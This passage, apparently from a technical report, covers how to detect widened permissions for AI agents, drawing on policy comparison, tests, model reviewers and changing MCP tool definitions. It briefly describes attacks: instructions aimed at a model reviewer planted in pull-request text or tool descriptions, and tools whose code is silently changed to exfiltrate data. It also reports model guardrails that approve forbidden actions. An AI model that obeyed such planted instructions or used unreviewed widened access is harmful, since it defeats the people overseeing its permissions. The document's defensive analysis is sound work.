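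Testing agents is a weak way to find widened permissions. In *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) made 1,084 changes to ten multi-agent systems, then ran the agents on test tasks. In one system, an airline's question-answering agent must not change seat bookings. If an editor removes that restriction, the agent still answers questions correctly and only sometimes tries to change a seat, so a test of whether it completes its tasks will usually pass. Of all the changes, 177 could lead to a forbidden tool call. Three ordinary kinds of test suite each detected between 40% and 56% of these. A suite that asked each agent to use each forbidden tool detected all 177, but they used that suite to decide which changes counted as detectable, so its score was guaranteed. The agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini, an old model, and a newer one might attempt forbidden calls more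 or less often.

| Experiment | Method of detection | Share of effective changes detected |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and Lee | Six conditions on the text, as worded | 36 of 75 (48%) |
| Lee and Lee | Six conditions, covering any relaxation | 69 of 75 (92%) |
| Martin and Xie | Sets of test requests | 38% to 59% |
| Xu and colleagues | One solver-built request per change | 100% |
| Kahani and Bagherzadeh | Ordinary test tasks for agents | 40% to 56% of changes that allowed a forbidden call |

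These percentages don't rank the methods precisely, because each team chose its own changes, and that choice can matter more than the method. In *Text2NGAC*, Habib, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used language models to turn written rules into NGAC graphs and built a checker to find mistakes in the graphs. The checker detected 99.7% of the 918 faults they seeded, but they had designed each kind of fault to trigger one of its checks. They then seeded four kinds of mistake that their language models had made. The checker detected at least 96.7% of the mistakes in each of three kinds, but only 9.2% of those in the fourth, in which a permission moves from a specific category to a broader one that contains it.

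In a hospital policy, for example, permission to see a patient's ID number could become permission to see the whole patient record. The checker accepts this because the graph is still well formed and the broader permission covers the ID number, as the written rule requires. Comparing the policy with a correct earlier version would reveal the extra access, but a new policy has no earlier version. Habib and colleagues therefore checked permissions against the written rule and flagged any that covered a broad category when the rule named something more specific within it. This found 114 of the 120 mistakes and also flagged between 2.3% and 5.3% of the correct permissions, few enough for a person to check.

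## Automatic checks, human reviewers and model reviewers in the change process

A comparison tool helps only if it runs before an edit takes effect and somebody acts on the result. Many companies therefore keep their policies in text files and treat edits like code changes, a practice known as policy as code. A developer proposes an edit in a pull request, a request to merge it into the official version. Programs check the edit, a colleague reviews it, and a pipeline (software that runs these steps in order) deploys the new version.

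Suppose the retailer's finance team wants to raise the agent's refund limit from "under $500" to "under $600", and a developer edits the rule. Each step of the process can catch some mistakes in this edit and will miss others.

| Step | A mistake it can catch | A mistake it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Version control | An unrelated line that slipped into the edit, if somebody reads the text diff | A small change in wording with a large effect |
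| Schema validation | A misspelled argument, "amuont" | A limit of $6,000 |
| Tests on sample requests | The new rule still refuses a $550 refund | New access that no test covers |
| Semantic comparison | The edit also allows refunds on old orders | Finance never asked for the increase |
| Review | Finance never asked for the increase | An effect that the reviewer misreads |
| Trial on live traffic | A new prohibition blocks everyday refunds | New access that no agent has tried to use |

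Version control stores every version of the file with its author, so the team can restore an old one, but it doesn't record edits made directly in the cloud provider's console. Schema validation checks that a rule refers to real tools and gives their arguments the right type. AWS's *IAM policy validation* lists similar checks for AWS access policies, on grammar, the format of resource names, action names and condition keys. A dangerous rule can pass all of these checks if it is written correctly.

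### What sample requests can establish

Open Policy Agent, the engine that runs policies written in Rego, comes with a test runner. A test consists of a sample request and the expected decision. This one checks that the policy refuses a $1,000 refund:

```
test_large_refund_refused if {
    not allow with input as {"tool": "refund", "amount": 1000}
}
```

If the test passes, the policy refuses that request given the other data the test supplies. The test doesn't show whether the policy would refuse a $999 refund. Suppose the retailer has this test and another that checks that a $100 refund goes through. Both pass whether the limit is $500, $600 or $900. Open Policy Agent can also report which lines of a policy the tests have exercised, but these two tests exercise the whole refund rule and still wouldn't detect most changes to the limit.

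A boundary test that expects the policy to refuse exactly $500 would fail as soon as the limit rose. The developer would then have to change the expected answer in the same pull request, and a reviewer can understand that change without reading any Rego. But a developer who has misunderstood the rule may think the test is wrong and change it too.

Tests can also reveal mistakes that a comparison of versions cannot. If the old policy wrongly allowed refunds on year-old orders, a new policy with the same flaw counts as equivalent, but a test that checks for a refusal fails on both. Teams that use Rego rely on tests more than Cedar users do, because they cannot count on a proof for every edit. Testing only a few samples is a weak substitute for a proof, as Martin and Xie's experiments showed.

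### AWS's check for new access

AWS sells semantic comparison as a service for the policies that govern access to its cloud. AWS's *CheckNoNewAccess* documents a function that takes the existing policy, the new policy and the policy type (identity or resource). An identity policy grants permissions to a user or role, and a resource policy is attached to something like a storage bucket. The function returns PASS if the new policy allows no new access and FAIL if it "might" allow some. PASS is therefore a guarantee, but a policy that adds no access can still get a FAIL, as one would expect from Zelkova, whose translation is sound but not complete.

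AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* gives an example in which the existing policy lets users start and stop a server if its "Owner" tag matches their user name. The new policy omits that condition, so users could stop one another's servers, and the check returns FAIL.

When the result is FAIL, the function returns a description and the position of the statement responsible. The response has no field for an example request, so the reviewer has to work out which requests the statement newly allows. The function can also return an error, for instance when it receives too many calls or cannot process a policy. A pipeline has to treat an error as a FAIL, or an unchecked edit could take effect.

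The same function can compare a policy with a fixed upper limit. The team passes a reference policy in the field meant for the existing one, and FAIL then means that the new policy may exceed the limit. AWS builds a pipeline that runs this comparison when a developer opens a pull request and also checks the new policy against a list of sensitive actions. If either check fails, the pipeline posts a comment on the pull request, which people can use to decide whether to merge. After a merge, it runs both checks again and deploys the policy only if they pass. A team could also let passing edits merge without a human reviewer, so that security staff spend their time on edits that fail.

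How much this check protects depends on the reference policy. In AWS's example, the policy allows everything except handing certain powerful roles to other services. The developer's edit hands over one of those roles and also lets a server delete database tables. The check against the reference policy catches only the role transfer. The pipeline catches the deletion because someone had put that action on the sensitive list. Without that entry, the new permission to delete tables would have passed as conforming.

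CheckNoNewAccess has other limits that matter for agents:

- It covers AWS access policies and not Cedar, so the retailer could use it for the role its agent runs under but not for the gateway's refund rule.
- It compares one document with another, so it can miss access that arises from several policies together, as in the case of the photo bucket.
- Administrators who edit a policy in AWS's console can skip it. AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* describes the comparison there as an optional step, and AWS charges for each one.

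### A refund limit that rises in steps

The two kinds of comparison can give different results when a policy changes more than once. Suppose the retailer's reference policy allows refunds under $600. A developer raises the limit from $500 to $600, and a few months later another developer raises it to $700. A third developer then lowers it to $650.

| Edit | Compared with the previous version | Compared with the reference policy |
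|---|---|---|
| Under $500 → under $600 | More permissive: $550 | Within the limit |
| Under $600 → under $700 | More permissive: $650 | Exceeds the limit: $650 |
| Under $700 → under $650 | Less permissive | Exceeds the limit: $620 |

The comparison with the previous version reports both increases, but each approver sees a rise of only $100. If both find that reasonable, the agent can refund $200 more than it could at the start, although nobody considered a $200 increase. The comparison with the reference policy would stop a $700 limit no matter how many edits the team took to reach it.

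A check against the reference policy alone would miss the rise from $500 to $600. If the retailer published every edit that stayed within the reference policy, every agent with a lower limit could drift up to $600 without anyone deciding that it should. Comparing each edit with the agent's current policy as well prevents this. An edit that adds no access and stays within the reference limit can go through automatically, one that adds access within that limit needs an approver, and one that adds access above it needs a decision from whoever set it.

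A gate that blocks everything above the reference policy would also block the reduction to $650, leaving the $700 limit in force. It makes more sense to allow the reduction and raise a separate alarm about the remaining excess. A team can also compare each new version with the last one it reviewed in full, which would show the whole rise since that review even if the policy never reached the upper limit.

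### What AgentCore checks

AgentCore, the AWS product that contains the retailer's gateway and policy engine, runs an analysis of its own before a policy takes effect. When someone attaches policies to a gateway, AWS analyzes the whole set together, and the operation fails if the analysis finds a logical error. AWS gives three examples:

- A rule permits refunds only if the customer's tier is both Gold and Platinum, so it can never apply.
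- A rule permits bulk discounts if the quantity is at least 100 or below 100, so it always applies.
- One rule permits refunds under $100 for Gold customers, while another forbids all refunds under $500 for them, so the permission has no effect.

None of these mistakes depends on what the policy allowed before, though they are real and easy to overlook in a long policy. AWS also writes that the analysis detects "unintended authorization outcomes", which could suggest something broader, but its examples for this stage are of the kinds above. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the product's current overview, describes checks for policies that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy. PolicyLayer's *policy_generation_list_assets* lists the possible findings for policies that AgentCore generates from plain English. They include ALLOW_ALL, ALLOW_NONE, DENY_ALL and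 DENY_NONE, and no finding on the list concerns an earlier version of the policy.

AWS's *CreatePolicy* takes the new rule and a setting for how to handle findings. Its *update-policy* takes the identifier of the rule to change and the new text, which AgentCore validates against the schema before applying. Attaching a policy engine to a gateway requires only the engine's address and a mode. None of these operations has a field for a reference policy, and the documentation describes no comparison with the version already in force, even though AgentCore stores that version.

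AgentCore's documented checks therefore test for logical errors, not for widened authority. If a developer raised the retailer's refund limit from $500 to $5,000, the change would pass because the rule would still fit the schema, still refuse some refunds and conflict with nothing. The edit that let the agent discount 73 limited-edition units would pass for the same reasons. AWS offers a separate open-source command-line tool that makes the comparison needed to catch such edits, but the retailer has to build it into its own pipeline.

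By default, AgentCore rejects a new policy if the analysis has any findings, but developers can also turn off this blocking with the setting IGNORE_ALL_FINDINGS. AWS recommends the setting only for people who understand and accept the findings. However, the sample command in AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* uses it, and some developers will probably copy that command unchanged.

### Trying a policy on live traffic

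In LOG_ONLY mode, AgentCore evaluates a trial policy on every real request and records the result without enforcing it. It also counts how many decisions the policy would have changed. AWS treats a count that stays at zero as a sign that the policy will not block current traffic.

A count of zero is much weaker evidence about widening. Suppose the retailer's active rule has a $500 refund limit, and the retailer adds a trial rule alongside it that permits refunds under $600. AgentCore counts a changed decision each time the agent requests a refund between those amounts. If the agent requests none during the trial, the count stays at zero even though the new rule is wider. The count will probably also be zero for a trial rule covering a tool that the agent cannot use yet, because the gateway omits any tool it would always refuse from the list it gives the agent.

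Loosening a prohibition is even harder to try out. The retailer forbids refunds on orders more than 90 days old. Suppose a developer wants to change this to 120 days and adds the looser prohibition as a trial. The original is still active and refuses a refund on a 100-day-old order, so the trial never changes a decision and the count stays at zero however many such refunds the agent requests.

Changing a rule's mode can widen access. Switching an active prohibition to LOG_ONLY lifts it, even though the rule's text stays the same. Switching the whole policy engine to LOG_ONLY prevents every policy from blocking calls. A comparison of two catalogs should therefore include each rule's mode as well as its text.

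### Rules that depend on earlier calls

AWS now lets customers write rules about what an agent has already done in Dogwood, a language that extends Cedar. AWS's *Temporal policies* gives the example of a rule that permits an agent to sell shares only if somebody approved the same sale within the past hour. Unlike Cedar rules, these rules can express running totals and required approvals. But according to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), Cedar's analysis tools do not support them, so a policy set that contains one can no longer go through the semantic comparison.

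Tests and reviewers can miss a small edit that widens an agent's authority. In an example that InfoQ takes from AWS, a policy limits an agent's transfers to $5,000 in total, and the agent sends three transfers of $2,000 at once. If the policy adds up the requests, it blocks the third. If it adds up the responses instead, it allows all three, because a response arrives only when a transfer has finished and there are none yet to count. The two policies differ by one word, and a test that waits for each transfer to finish before sending the next may not reveal the difference. To catch it, the reviewer would have to know that agents make calls in parallel and recognize that this matters here.

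Publishing a rule change can itself give an agent extra uses of a permission. When someone adds or updates a rule that depends on session history, AgentCore ends all open sessions that rely on such rules, and a new session starts with an empty history. If a rule allows one refund per session, an agent that has already made its refund can make another after the update, even if the update made the rules stricter. An agent that had an approval but had not yet used it has to get it again.

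### How people handle a refused request

Human reviewers are supposed to catch what the programs miss, but they often misread policies, as participants in Vatsa and colleagues' user study did when they had no summary of a change's effect. Researchers have studied reviewers less than the administrators who make the edits, particularly those who widen a policy after someone was denied access they needed.

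Xu, Naing and colleagues (2017), in *How Do System Administrators Resolve Access-Denied Issues in the Real World?*, found that many fixes for access-denied complaints granted too much access, often because the administrator tried one change after another until the refusal went away. They blame this partly on error messages that don't identify which rule blocked the request. Shen, Shan and Zhou, in *Multiview*, cite the study's overall finding that 38.1% of the cases introduced a security misconfiguration.

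Shen and colleagues point out that users tell administrators when they are refused access, but rarely notice or complain when they have too much. Online advice doesn't help administrators much either. In one forum thread about a web server that refused access, the top-voted answer was to turn off the server's access control completely.

In one of their examples, Alice, a volunteer, needs to read the 2021 applications on a university's server, but only the group "staff" can open that folder. The administrator can write a new rule for the 2021 folder, but it is easier to give Alice access to the applications from every year, or to add her to "staff", whose members can also open other things. Alice can read the 2021 applications in all three cases, so testing whether her problem is solved does not show which fix the administrator chose.

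Shen and colleagues built a tool, Multiview, that proposes several fixes, keeps each one as narrow as possible and shows what else each one would allow. They tested it on 11 system professionals and nine graduate students, who worked on five real cases of refused access. The tool cut the share of insecure fixes from 44.0% to 2.0% and the time people needed by 62%. The sample is small and the researchers were testing their own tool, but the difference is large enough to suggest that administrators grant too much mainly because they cannot see the effects of their edits, not because they don't care about them. In a separate test, Multiview diagnosed only 89 of 112 real cases.

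Similarly, a developer whose agent has just had a $550 refund refused could make the error disappear by raising the limit to $600, deleting the limit, or giving the agent a supervisor's role. A semantic comparison of the whole catalog distinguishes these fixes because it reports what else each one allows.

### Language models as policy writers

Developers can also describe a rule in plain English and let a language model write it. In AgentCore, the model drafts Cedar rules, AgentCore validates them against the schema, and a solver looks for rules that allow everything, refuse everything or contain impossible conditions. The model then uses the findings to correct its draft. AWS writes that this loop makes the rules significantly more accurate, but it publishes no error rates. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* announces a similar feature for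 Dogwood, but Cedar's comparison is not available there to check the result.

Older results show how much the method around the model matters. Subramaniam and Krishnan (2024), in *Intent-Based Access Control*, generated 100 policy documents of each of six kinds and had ChatGPT-based systems translate them into database permissions. With simple prompts, the translations scored at most 7% on the paper's accuracy measure. A more structured method, C3, scored between 69% and 100%, depending on the kind of document. In one of its mistakes, C3 let a user read the customer table but left out the rule's permission to pass that access on to others, so the user got less than the rule intended. Current models would certainly do better, but omissions like this are hard to spot because the result looks complete. If the omitted part were a restriction, the mistake would widen access.

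A solver can find such a mistake only if it has something to compare the rule with. *Can AI Generate Authorization Policy Safely?*, an article from the authorization company Permit.io, recommends that people first break a requirement into small statements that a program can test. For example, a billing agent may start a refund only if a manager has delegated the task and the amount is under a threshold. A model then drafts the policy, and a verifier checks it against each statement. If a check fails, the verifier returns a counterexample and the model tries again. People settle any remaining conflicts. The article says this is the idea behind AutoCedar, a system that writes Cedar policies.

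The approach expresses what people intended in a form the solver can use, and reviewers approve a list of short statements instead of a policy. But the solver can't detect that a statement is missing. If the list doesn't mention old orders, a policy that allows refunds on them satisfies every statement. The article reports no measurements, and Permit.io sells software for enforcing such policies.

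### Language models as reviewers

In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models respect differences in permission when everything else about an action stays the same. They wrote 50 scenarios, each with one fixed action, such as a refund, and four versions of the evidence about who had authorized it. In two versions the action is allowed, for example because a delegation is still active, and in the other two it is forbidden, for example because someone has revoked it. A model that always approves or always refuses therefore gets half of the cases wrong. Three security experts labeled all 200 cases independently and agreed on 186 before discussing the rest.

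Eight guardrails, which are models or model-based programs that approve or refuse an agent's actions, judged 160 of these cases. Qwen3.5-27B, a general model, and Safeguard, an OpenAI model for applying written policies, made no mistakes. The other six did make mistakes, including Qwen3Guard, which let through 72 of the 80 forbidden actions. It checks for harmful content, not missing permission, and a refund request contains nothing offensive.

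Jing and colleagues also gave three of the models 1,215 requests with formal policies, mostly from public examples for Cedar and for OpenFGA, another authorization system. The policy engines supplied the correct answers. The researchers then chained the models so that a request went through only if every model approved it.

| Reviewer | Forbidden requests approved (of 448) | Allowed requests approved (of 767) |
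|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 261 | 656 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 757 |
| Safeguard | 12 | 588 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, then Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 648 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, then Safeguard | 0 | 586 |

A second reviewer can catch many of a weak first reviewer's errors. Adding Qwen3.5-27B after Qwen3.5-9B removed 260 of 261 wrong approvals and blocked only eight requests that the policies allowed. But adding Safeguard after Qwen3.5-27B removed one wrong approval and blocked 171 allowed requests. When the weaker Qwen3.5-9B reviewed after Qwen3.5-27B, it removed no wrong approvals and blocked 109 allowed requests. Two reviewers are therefore safer than one only in a narrow sense, and frustrated users may respond to wrong refusals by granting broader permissions.

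Qwen3.5-27B's only wrong approval was a typical mistake about scope. It treated Bob's ownership of a document as permission to open the folder containing it. Safeguard made the opposite kind of mistake. It denied Diana access to an expense she had submitted, because it missed an indirect path through which the policy gave her access.

The number of blocked actions was a poor measure of a reviewer's judgment. In one run, Qwen3.5-9B had to give its findings and evidence in a structured format, and all 80 forbidden actions were blocked. It correctly refused only 22 of them. The other 58 were blocked because its answers were unusable, and the same fault blocked most of the allowed actions. Forcing the output into a valid format fixed this and raised the number of allowed actions that went through from 10 to 71.

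The study covers single requests, not policy edits, so it doesn't measure how well a model would predict what an edit allows. It also tested fairly small models, and the strongest current ones may make fewer mistakes. But when a formal policy covers a request, there is little reason to use even a very good model to judge it, because the policy engine gives the exact answer. Likewise, the solver is better suited to checking whether two versions of a policy differ.

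### Whether somebody meant to widen the policy

A solver cannot determine whether a widening was intended. Suppose two pull requests both raise the refund limit from $500 to $600. One links to a finance team request for the increase, and the other is titled "fix formatting". The edits are identical, so the solver returns the same result for both. A reviewer who reads the accompanying text can see that only the first does what its author was asked to do. Jing and colleagues' scenarios likewise pair one action with differing evidence of authorization. Two models scored perfectly on them, which suggests that models can do this kind of reading, but whether they do it as well for edits is untested.

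Subramaniam and Krishnan went some way toward this by having a model compare a company's written access policy with the permissions in its database. They define a database as compliant if everything it allows is also allowed by the written policy, which is the same relation that a solver tests between two formal policies:

```
for every user u and database command t:
    if the database allows (u, t), the written policy allows (u, t)
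```

No solver can prove this because one side is ordinary English, and Subramaniam and Krishnan acknowledge that they cannot formally verify the result. On their own benchmark, their system scored 0.99 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed violations and false alarms. It did much better when a program first discarded pairs of rules that didn't name the same things in the database, leaving the model fewer to compare.

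A solver and a model can divide the work on a policy edit in a similar way. The solver first finds what the edit newly allows, and the model then compares each witness with the stated purpose. If finance asked for refunds up to $600 and the solver finds $550 refunds on both a ten-day-old order and a 120-day-old one, the model can flag the second as something nobody asked for. A person could do the same, but the model can do it for every edit, including the many a busy reviewer would skim. AWS expects human-led reviews to supply the context that automated analysis lacks. It warns that reviews done only by hand happen too rarely to catch problems in time, and that findings from automation alone lead to no action.

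Letting the model raise objections is safer than letting it approve a widening on its own, because a mistaken objection only delays a legitimate edit, while a mistaken approval grants new access. The text that explains an edit is also easier to fake than the edit's effect. Anyone who can write a pull request's description can claim that finance asked for the change, or include instructions aimed at the model, so the model should get finance's request from the system where finance recorded it.

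## Tools that change after they have been approved

A tool vendor can widen an agent's authority by releasing a new version of its server, even if the company's policy stays the same. The release doesn't trigger the company's change process, which begins when somebody at the company proposes an edit.

### A rule that covers tools nobody has written yet

Suppose the retailer connects its agent to a product-catalog server with five tools, all of which only read data. Instead of naming the tools, the developer writes one rule:

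```
permit  any tool on the catalog server
```

A month later the vendor adds a sixth tool, `delete_product`. The rule covers it, so the agent can now delete products.

Cedar's comparison command would miss this change because it checks both policies against a single schema, which lists the tools, so the team has to choose between the old tool list and the new one.

| Schema | Tools the old policy allows | Tools the new policy allows | Result |
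|---|---|---|---|
| Old, with five tools | 5 | 5 | Equivalent |
| New, with six tools | 6 | 6 | Equivalent |

The vendor added `delete_product` this month, so the old schema doesn't include it. With the new schema, the command applies last month's policy to the tool, and that policy would have allowed it. The output gains a line for `delete_product`, but marks it "equivalent".

The team can get the right answer from the same command by using the new schema and adding a prohibition to the old policy. That side then allows only what the agent could really do at the time:

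```
old:     permit  any tool on the catalog server
         forbid  any tool except the five on the saved list
new:     permit  any tool on the catalog server
schema:  six tools
```

The result for `delete_product` is now "more permissive". If the vendor adds an argument to an existing tool, the old side needs a similar line that forbids calls that use the argument. A program can write these lines if someone saved the old tool list.

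The developer could also have named the five tools in the rule, and default deny would then have refused the sixth. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* proposes that hosts keep such a closed list for every server and check it on each call. An agent permitted to call only `gmail.search` could not call `gmail.deleteAllMessages`, even if the server offered it. The drawback is that somebody has to add every useful new tool by hand.

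### How a client learns that the tools have changed

A client's list of a server's tools comes from the last reply to its `tools/list` request. Since the July 2026 revision of MCP, a client has to subscribe to be notified of changes to that list. According to Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026), the client opens a notification stream with the setting `toolsListChanged: true`, and the server confirms which kinds of notice it will send. Servers must not send notices that a client did not request. If the connection to a local server is lost, the client has to subscribe again, because the server keeps no record of earlier subscriptions.

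A server that supports these notices "should" send one when its tools change, which in standards language is a recommendation, not a requirement. The notice does not describe the change. In an example from the Model Context Protocol TypeScript SDK documentation, a developer changes a tool's description to "Run the weekly report and email it", and the SDK sends the same message as it does for a new tool. To find out what is different, the client must request the list again and compare it with a saved copy.

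Clients that don't subscribe to tool list updates rely on an expiry time, which sets how long they may reuse a list (five minutes in the Model Context Protocol's example). A client with an outdated list may not know about a new tool yet, but its calls still run whatever code the server has now, so the old list doesn't protect it against changed code.

When a tool changes after approval, the Model Context Protocol specification doesn't require the client to show the user what changed or ask for consent again. It recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call, and that applications make clear which tools the model can use. It also allows the tool list to depend on the caller's credentials, so an administrator's saved copy may differ from the list the agent receives.

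### How often tools change

Tools change a lot over a server's life. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traced 9,273 versions of 515 servers. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of a server's original tools and removed another 22.1%. Servers also tended to gain tools and arguments over time.

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *SchemaCaps*, examined which of these changes widen what an agent can do. They ran 604 releases of 39 servers, published between January 2025 and September 2026, and compared the tool lists of successive releases. They found 907 added tools and 1,197 changes to the argument schemas of existing tools.

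Desktop Commander, a server that lets an agent run commands on a computer, made one of these changes. In version 0.1.34, its `execute_command` tool accepted a command and a time limit. Version 0.1.35 added a `shell` argument, which sets the program that interprets the command. The same text can mean different things to different interpreters, so a policy that checks only the command's text can no longer determine what will run.

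Developers would call this a backward-compatible update because every call that worked before still works. The new schema accepts everything the old one did, and often more. Widened permissions also allow everything the old ones did and more, so a compatibility check gives no warning of them. Of the 580 backward-compatible changes, 412 widened at least one argument. Many of those arguments were probably harmless, such as the number of results per page. By the paper's own assessment, at least 76 changes added or widened an argument that affects what the tool acts on, where data goes or how a command runs.

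These cases were concentrated in a few servers. A search for suspicious argument names flagged 84 changes, 62 of them in two servers and none in the official reference servers. Ameur and colleagues chose popular servers instead of a random sample, so their counts show that such widenings occur but not how common they are.

The official MCP registry, where clients look up servers by name, doesn't show these changes, because its entries record a server's description, software packages and web address but not its tool definitions. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) compared these entries for 8,900 servers with more than one version. Just over half had changed something, and 40.6% had made at least one "silent" change, in which the identifiers stayed the same.

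That figure overstates the problem because it includes every reworded description, and 36.4% of the servers had changed theirs. The description is a blurb of at most 100 characters (Bharti, 2026, *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*). More seriously, 370 servers (4.2%) moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

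Bharti followed the registry for 89 days and found that 11.9% of server records changed within a month. About three-quarters of the servers never changed, while the most active 5% accounted for 61% of all changes. The registry doesn't show changes to the tools, but if those changes follow the same pattern, most of a team's alerts will come from a few servers that change often.

### Pinned hashes and signed definitions

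A vendor can add a tool, change a tool's description or argument schema, or change its code without changing its definition. The usual defense is to save a hash of each tool's definition when somebody approves it. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and in practice any change to the text produces a different code. The open-source program mcpseal, for instance, hashes each tool's name, description and argument schema and saves the hashes in a file that developers keep with their code. It then runs between the client and the server and blocks a tool whose definition no longer matches its saved hash.

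What a hash can detect depends on what goes into it:

```
saved hash = H(name, description, argument schema)
```

The hash does not cover the server's code, so it stays the same if the vendor rewrites the code but leaves the three texts alone. A hash of the description alone detects even fewer changes. Ameur and colleagues tested an older version of the scanner mcp-scan, which hashed only the description, and it gave no warning when only a tool's schema widened.

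Developers should also save each tool's full definition next to its hash, so that a reviewer of the pull request can see what changed, such as a new argument called `shell`. The hashes alone would show only that the definition had changed.

Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, propose adding signatures and version numbers. In their Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, the provider signs each definition, which includes the permissions the tool needs, and must issue a new version for any change. The client handles a definition as follows:

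1. It checks the signature with the provider's public key and rejects the tool if the check fails.
2. If the user has never approved the tool, it asks for approval.
3. If the version number is higher than the approved one, it asks again.
4. If the version number is the same but the hash differs, it logs possible tampering and asks again.
5. If the version is older than the approved one, a policy decides whether to allow it, warn the user or block it.

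The signature shows who issued the definition, so an impostor can't pass as a well-known tool's provider by copying its description. But a provider that turns malicious can still sign a harmful definition, and the user's decision in step 3 is then the only protection.

A definition can also include a hash of the tool's API contract, a document that lists the operations of the service behind the tool and the data they exchange. This makes changes behind the tool visible, as Bhatt and colleagues argue, but only if those changes alter the contract. In one of their own examples, the provider of a wallpaper tool rewrites the server's code to search the user's documents for financial data, while keeping the name and version number. If the provider also leaves the contract alone, the signature is still valid and the version and hash still match, so nothing triggers a new request for approval.

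| Check | New tool | Changed description or schema | Changed code, same definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed list of tool names | Refuses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Hash of the description | Has no saved hash for it | Detects a new description only | Misses it |
| Hash of the full definition | Has no saved hash for it | Detects it | Misses it |
| ETDI | Asks for approval | Asks for approval | Detects it only if the API contract changes |
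| Official registry | Misses it | Misses it | Shows a new package version at most |

The MCP specification requires none of these checks. A proposal to add pinned hashes was still open on May 1, 2026, according to MCP Hangar's *ADR-004*, and Model Context Protocol's list of changes for July does not include it. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026), a draft submitted in August to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, would add signed tool definitions. For now, a company that wants these protections has to add them itself.

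### Asking for consent again

When a client detects a change, it has to decide whether to ask the user about it. A client that relies on hashes can tell only that something changed, so it also asks about corrected typos and new restrictions. Ameur and colleagues propose asking only when the new schema might accept something that the old one did not. This applies the idea of semantic comparison to a tool's arguments instead of to a policy.

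They counted how often each rule would have asked about existing tools in their 604 releases.

| The client asks again after | Questions | Compatible widenings accepted without asking (of 412) |
|---|---|---|
| Any change to the definition | 2,004 | 0 |
| Any change to the argument schema | 1,197 | 0 |
| A change that might break old calls | 617 | 412 |
| A change that might widen the schema | 645 | 0 |

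Checking for widening requires only 28 more questions than checking for broken calls, and it catches every widening that the broken-call check accepts. The reduction compared with asking about everything is smaller than it appears in the table, because every rule also triggers questions about the 907 new tools. Including those, the total falls by a little under half, from 2,911 questions to 1,552. Ameur and colleagues acknowledge that users faced with that many questions may still approve them without reading them.

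A schema change can widen a tool's authority even if the old schema would have accepted every new call. Suppose a reporting tool has an optional recipient argument that defaults to the team's address, and the vendor removes the argument. Every call under the new schema was also valid under the old one, but a call without a recipient used to send the report to the team, and now the destination depends on the server. The SchemaCaps rule therefore treats the removal of a default as a possible widening. An earlier version of the rule, which lacked this check and one other, silently accepted 27 widenings in a test with 600 generated changes.

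The SchemaCaps rule also ignores changes to tool descriptions, which avoids 807 questions. But this leaves agents less protected, because the model reads the description when it chooses a tool, and an attacker can put instructions there.

Browser and phone makers have dealt with a similar problem for much longer. As Ameur and colleagues note, browsers disable an extension when an update adds a permission. Android's app store used to ask users to accept any permissions that an update added. In 2014 Google relaxed this by grouping permissions, so that if a user had already accepted one permission in a group, an update could add another from the same group without the store asking again. The retailer's "any tool on the catalog server" rule has the same weakness, since accepting a broad category also accepts whatever somebody adds to it later.

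Studies of Android show both why renewed consent is needed and why it often fails. *Permission Evolution in the Android Ecosystem* (Wei, Gomez et al., 2012) found that apps tended to use more permissions over time, and that a growing share of popular apps had more than they needed. In *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha et al., 2012), only 17% of participants paid attention to permissions when installing an app, and only 3% of those in an online survey could answer all three questions about what permissions meant. People who ignore a list at installation are unlikely to study a longer one after an update, so a client should request consent rarely and say in plain words what the tool can do that it couldn't before.

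Browser extensions are only partly comparable to MCP tools, because the browser enforces an extension's permissions. An extension without access to a site can't read that site, even if an update adds code to do so. A tool's argument schema limits what the agent may send to the tool, but not what the tool's code does afterward. Kraishan points out that this code runs with access to the user's credentials, network connection and files.

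### What today's clients do

Asking users to renew their consent assumes that they consented in the first place. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) examined 41 open-source hosts, including applications and developer kits. By default, 32 had no approval step before an ordinary tool call, and only seven asked the user for approval. In 39 hosts, a server's warning that a tool was destructive made no difference. Seven of the developer kits had an approval option, but it was off by default.

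Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight clients and scanners to see what happens when a tool's authority widens after approval. They tested four of these with a server that changed a file-reading tool mid-session. The tool was no longer restricted to certain folders and gained an argument for sending data to a web address, but its name and description stayed the same. The official TypeScript and Python kits passed on the new version without comparing it with the old one. Vercel's AI kit did the same by default, although developers can turn on a check that reports any change. The fourth was the version of mcp-scan that checked only descriptions, which had not changed.

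For the other four, the evidence comes from source code or documentation. VS Code ties each approval to the tool's name, so an approval remains valid when the tool's schema changes. Claude Code's rules also match names, according to its documentation. The survey's results for Claude Desktop and Cursor were inconclusive. None of the six products with a clear result asked for approval of the wider tool.

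Some clients are slow to update their tool lists. In *MCP*, a feature request on Cursor's forum, a user reported that Cursor's command-line client ignored change notices and kept its old tool list until the next session. This accidental delay isn't a safeguard, because the next session loads the new tools without review.

As a coarser control, administrators can restrict which servers a client loads. In Claude Code, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a list of allowed servers determines which ones may start but not what their tools may do. If the list identifies servers by name, a user can get any server allowed by naming it "github", so identifying servers by address or start command is safer. An administrator can also require the user's approval before every call to a particular tool. This doesn't detect changes to the tool, but it gives the user a chance to notice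 an unfamiliar argument.

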